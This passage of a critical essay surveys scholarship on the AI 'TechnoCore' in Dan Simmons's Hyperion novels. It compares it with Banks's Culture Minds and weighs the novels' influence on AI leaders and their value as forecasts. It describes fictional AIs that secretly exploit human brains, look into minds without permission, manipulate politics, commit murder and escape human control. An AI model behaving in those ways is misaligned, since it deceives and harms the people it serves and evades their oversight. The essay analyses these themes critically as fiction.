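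In Clute's account, Aenea directs the larger scheme that the last two novels reveal, manipulating time and even arranging her own martyrdom. If so, the Core is much less of a mastermind, but Aenea is also harder to admire. She asks her followers to choose for themselves, and their choice means less if she has arranged the options. Her defenders could reply that she knows how she will die but hasn't planned the events that lead to it.

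Clute also thinks the novels are about science fiction itself. Each pilgrim tells a tale in a different style drawn from the genre's history, so the Core is partly Simmons's play on a stock character, the scheming computer.

In *Tietoisuuden virtausta kvasihavainnoituvissa Gibson-matriiseissa*, a Finnish master's thesis on *Hyperion*, Ahonen (2022) traces the AIs' virtual world largely to William Gibson's *Neuromancer*. Simmons acknowledges the debt by including a legendary hacker called Cowboy Gibson. Ahonen also finds the AIs surprisingly human. They play politics, and one resorts to physical murder in a dispute that readers might expect machines to settle by calculation.

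Other parts are closer to fantasy. Johnny doesn't live on Hyperion as a remote-controlled body because its datasphere can't carry his mind. This implies that consciousness is something other than data, which would be an odd belief for a society of programs.

Ahonen concludes that Simmons's AIs recycle older ideas and that scholars hardly need to study them further. This is partly right. Clute compares the Core, which lives in the farcaster network, with the AI in Orson Scott Card's *Xenocide* (1991), which lives in an interstellar communications network, and Card had already introduced that character in 1986. But Ahonen's thesis covers only the first novel, and the Core's use of travellers' brains, probably its least familiar feature, comes in the second.

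### Machines, empire or religion?

In the Consul's tale, humanity has spread through space for six centuries without meeting another intelligent species because somebody has been deliberately killing off any that might become a rival. Ahonen counts this among the Core's hostile policies, while Otero i Besolí blames the Hegemony, which wipes out alien life as it remakes planets for settlers. Much of the disagreement about the novels is over cases like this one, where humans do the killing and the Core benefits. Blaming only the Core understates the settlers' responsibility, since they got the planets.

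Otero i Besolí sorts the beings in the first two novels by whether humans remain at the centre and whether change comes through machinery or living tissue, and considers the second distinction more important. The Hegemony is human and the Core isn't, but they are allies and both rely on machinery. Resistance comes from the Ousters, who alter their own genes to suit their surroundings, and from the islanders of Maui-Covenant, who live alongside talking dolphins. On this reading, the novels criticise the machines and the empire together. The Hegemony's leader even has a corporate title, Senate CEO.

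The cruciform doesn't fit this scheme, because it is living tissue and, according to the thesis, the Core made it. Otero i Besolí treats the Bikura, who wear it, as an exception and leaves out the last two novels because he finds too little variety in how humans evolve there. But in those novels billions of people wear the cruciform. If the Core does its worst harm through living tissue, Simmons can't have been drawing his moral line between machinery and flesh.

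*Evolving Humanity and Mystical Empathy in Dan Simmons's Hyperion Cantos*, a paper for the American Academy of Religion's meeting in November 2025, takes nearly the opposite view of machines. It includes the convergence of humans and AI among the ways people might go beyond their present limits. Aenea, the daughter of a woman and a cybrid, is the obvious example. The paper sees self-serving powers of any kind as the villains, and it offers the novels as an answer to recent claims that "empathy is a sin", an idea the American theologian Joe Rigney had defended in a book that year. The reading is attractive, but a believer with a cruciform has also converged with AI, so convergence can't be good in itself.

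Clute finds Simmons's hostility to organised Christianity as unrelenting as Philip Pullman's in *His Dark Materials*, a fantasy trilogy from the same years. Saunders instead sees the Church in the novels as the lasting institution that people turn to when a technology raises questions about the soul. He compares it with the Church in Walter Miller's *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1959), which preserves technical knowledge through a dark age. But Simmons's Church cannot credibly judge the Core, because it has secretly come to rely on what the Core supplies. Clute's reading fits the plot better, though "unrelenting" is too strong, because two priests, Paul Duré and Father de Soya, come out of the story better than almost anyone in government.

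In his essay, Palmer examines how Simmons and Banks used the galactic empire, an old and rather adolescent kind of science fiction, to reflect on their own time. It was his first published work on the genre, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Palmer, Christopher*; he taught English literature at La Trobe University in Melbourne. His focus on empire helps explain parts of the story that don't depend on a scheming AI and that a simple warning about AI wouldn't need. When war approaches Hyperion, for example, the local people, whom the Hegemony calls "indigenies", wait in a refugee camp because the authorities won't let them leave.

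### Has the TechnoCore influenced people who work on AI?

The best evidence of influence would be a dated statement from a researcher that the novels gave them an idea or changed something they did, but mentions of the novels are much easier to find.

Saunders, who writes about the politics of AI but doesn't build it, comes closest, saying that the series was "quite formative to my thinking". He also reports that after Pope Leo's encyclical on AI in May 2026, a meme circulated that paired a *Hyperion* cover with a picture of Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, at the Vatican. So some people who follow AI know the books, though the meme isn't evidence that Olah has read them.

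A programmer who writes as parallelprogrammer claims in *Hyperion, Dan Simmons, And Life* (2026) that people widely cite *Hyperion* as prescient about AI and that even members of Congress have weighed in, but doesn't name any of them, so the claim is hard to check. The technology site Stuff opened an article on AI-free spaces by noting that Simmons's characters are always connected to an AI network. This is only a mention, and the journalist may just have wanted a vivid example.

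Names are even weaker evidence of a link to the novels. Meta is building a data centre called Hyperion in Louisiana, but it has another called Prometheus, and both names belong to Titans in Greek myth.

The best-documented link between the novels and AI research is the influence of Thomas Ray's experiment with artificial life on Simmons's account of where the Core came from. The novels may also have influenced researchers who read them as teenagers and never wrote about it.

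### Why do executives cite Banks?

Banks's Culture novels describe a society with no money and no need to work. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its ships and artificial worlds, and most of them look after people kindly.

Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, collect what technology leaders have said about Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Elon Musk has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described. Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his book club, and Jeff Bezos called Banks a personal favourite. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described the series as "the best picture of a post-AGI future" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in all areas). Boucher and McAvan also include Sam Altman of OpenAI, but their evidence is that commentators compare his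 company's vision with the Culture. Their survey of what these men and their circle read also includes Robert Heinlein, Isaac Asimov, Neal Stephenson and J. R. R. Tolkien, but not Simmons.

Musk named his family office after Banks's novel *Excession*, and SpaceX gave the names of two Culture ships to the floating platforms its rockets land on. (Boucher and McAvan mistakenly say the names belong to rockets.) Even these names show only that Musk likes the books, not that the books influenced how he runs his companies.

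Boucher and McAvan argue that the Culture novels give executives a ready-made picture of the future to justify what they already want to do. Their main example is Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, which does wrong for good ends under the direction of superintelligent machines called Minds. Someone building AI could find an excuse there for causing upheaval now in return for abundance later. That is possible, but the quotations they collect mostly praise the abundance and the friendly Minds. Dario Amodei of Anthropic discusses *The Player of Games* at the end of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), mainly to argue that fairness and cooperation tend to win in the long run, a belief that doesn't depend on Minds.

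The same executives don't cite the Core, presumably because they don't want investors to picture a machine that secretly uses its customers' brains. Boucher and McAvan quote a version of a well-known joke in which a company proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus, from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. The joke would apply to any executive who praised the TechnoCore.

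This doesn't explain why people who warn about AI haven't made the Core as famous as Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. The plot is probably part of the reason. The Core's secret comes out late in the second volume, and parallelprogrammer says that Simmons's work is impossible to discuss without spoiling it. Most Culture novels, by contrast, stand alone. Writers who want officials to take AI risk seriously may also prefer a less fantastical example, since Simmons's novels include time travel and a tree of thorns.

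Simmons's politics probably explain less, since billionaires recommend Banks even though he was a socialist who hated the super-rich. Defector's *Dan Simmons Is Dead, So It's Time To Read 'Hyperion'* (2026) does say that Simmons's later views make him awkward to recommend, and notes that two of his novels feature a global Islamic caliphate.

The two societies are more alike than their reputations suggest. In both, people live comfortably among machines far cleverer than they are, and depend on them for homes and transport. But as Ahonen points out, the Core works almost entirely out of sight. The Core also routinely looks into people's minds without permission, while in *Excession* the other Minds shun a ship called *Grey Area* for doing so.

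But the humans in the Culture couldn't enforce this taboo if the Minds dropped it. So an executive who offers the Culture as a picture of life after AGI is assuming that the machines will be kind, which is what people worried about AI want to see demonstrated.

### What readers said in 2026

Simmons died of a stroke in February 2026, aged 77. Defector's tribute, published the next month, recommends *Hyperion* as a sympathetic portrait of people and doesn't mention the Core. The omission is fair to the first novel, in which a reader can forget about the Core for hundreds of pages. The tribute adds that readers can do without the last two books, which reveal that the Core survived.

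Other readers went back to the novels because of AI. One blogger, rereading *Hyperion* after Simmons's death, noticed that people tend to talk about AGI as if there will be only one, with one opinion of humanity, whereas the Core has three camps that want different things. The blogger suggested that the future may be less uniform than people fear. In 2022, Ahonen had drawn a similar contrast within fiction, between the Core and the Blight, a single superintelligence that overruns much of the galaxy in Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

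The TechnoCore is made up of many AIs, which makes it a useful correction to the habit of saying "the AI". But many AIs aren't necessarily varied, since a million copies of one model could all share the same fault.

### Should anyone read the novels as a forecast?

Saunders thinks Simmons made a structural prediction, that the Catholic Church would end up judging what AI means for human dignity, and that it came true with the encyclical. Scoring fiction this way is unreliable because the reader picks the prediction afterwards. If the Pope had ignored AI, nobody would have counted that against Simmons, just as nobody counts the farcasters against him.

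Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, quotes the novelist Ursula Le Guin's view that science fiction describes and doesn't predict. He still tries to test its predictions more fairly, by scoring many stories against the same list of the main features of how AI really developed, including how companies built it, what it could do and how people came to use it. *Hyperion* isn't in the top five. The highest-scoring story is Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), about people who spend years teaching digital creatures that a company sells as companions.

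The Core's origin is probably a poor prediction of how AI came about, because its ancestors were tiny programs that copied themselves. Johnny, the Core's reconstruction of Keats, is probably a better one. He tells Lamia that the Core reconstructed Keats from letters, diaries, biographies and, above all, poems. A language model that imitates Keats also starts from what people have written. Few writers in 1989 imagined getting a personality out of text, though Simmons wasn't describing the same technique, since the Core also rebuilt the places where Keats had lived.

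The historian Jill Lepore told Brianne Kane, in *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong* (2026), that she finds some fiction "terrifyingly prescient". Her favourite example is E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people live in separate cells, a machine supplies everything, and they die when it breaks down. The story's ending resembles the fall of the farcasters.

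Lepore complains that technology leaders read such stories badly, and she credits Chiang with seeing why. In a 2017 essay, Chiang argued that when people in Silicon Valley imagine a superintelligence pursuing its goal regardless of the harm, they are describing how their own companies behave. Lepore's new book is about how machines got so much power and who gave it to them. She describes an emerging "Artificial State", in which machines owned by corporations govern people without their consent.

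The Core is most misleading as a forecast in that nobody owns it. Readers who expect the future to look like Simmons's novels will watch for AIs that break away from human control, and may give too little attention to the companies that still control theirs.
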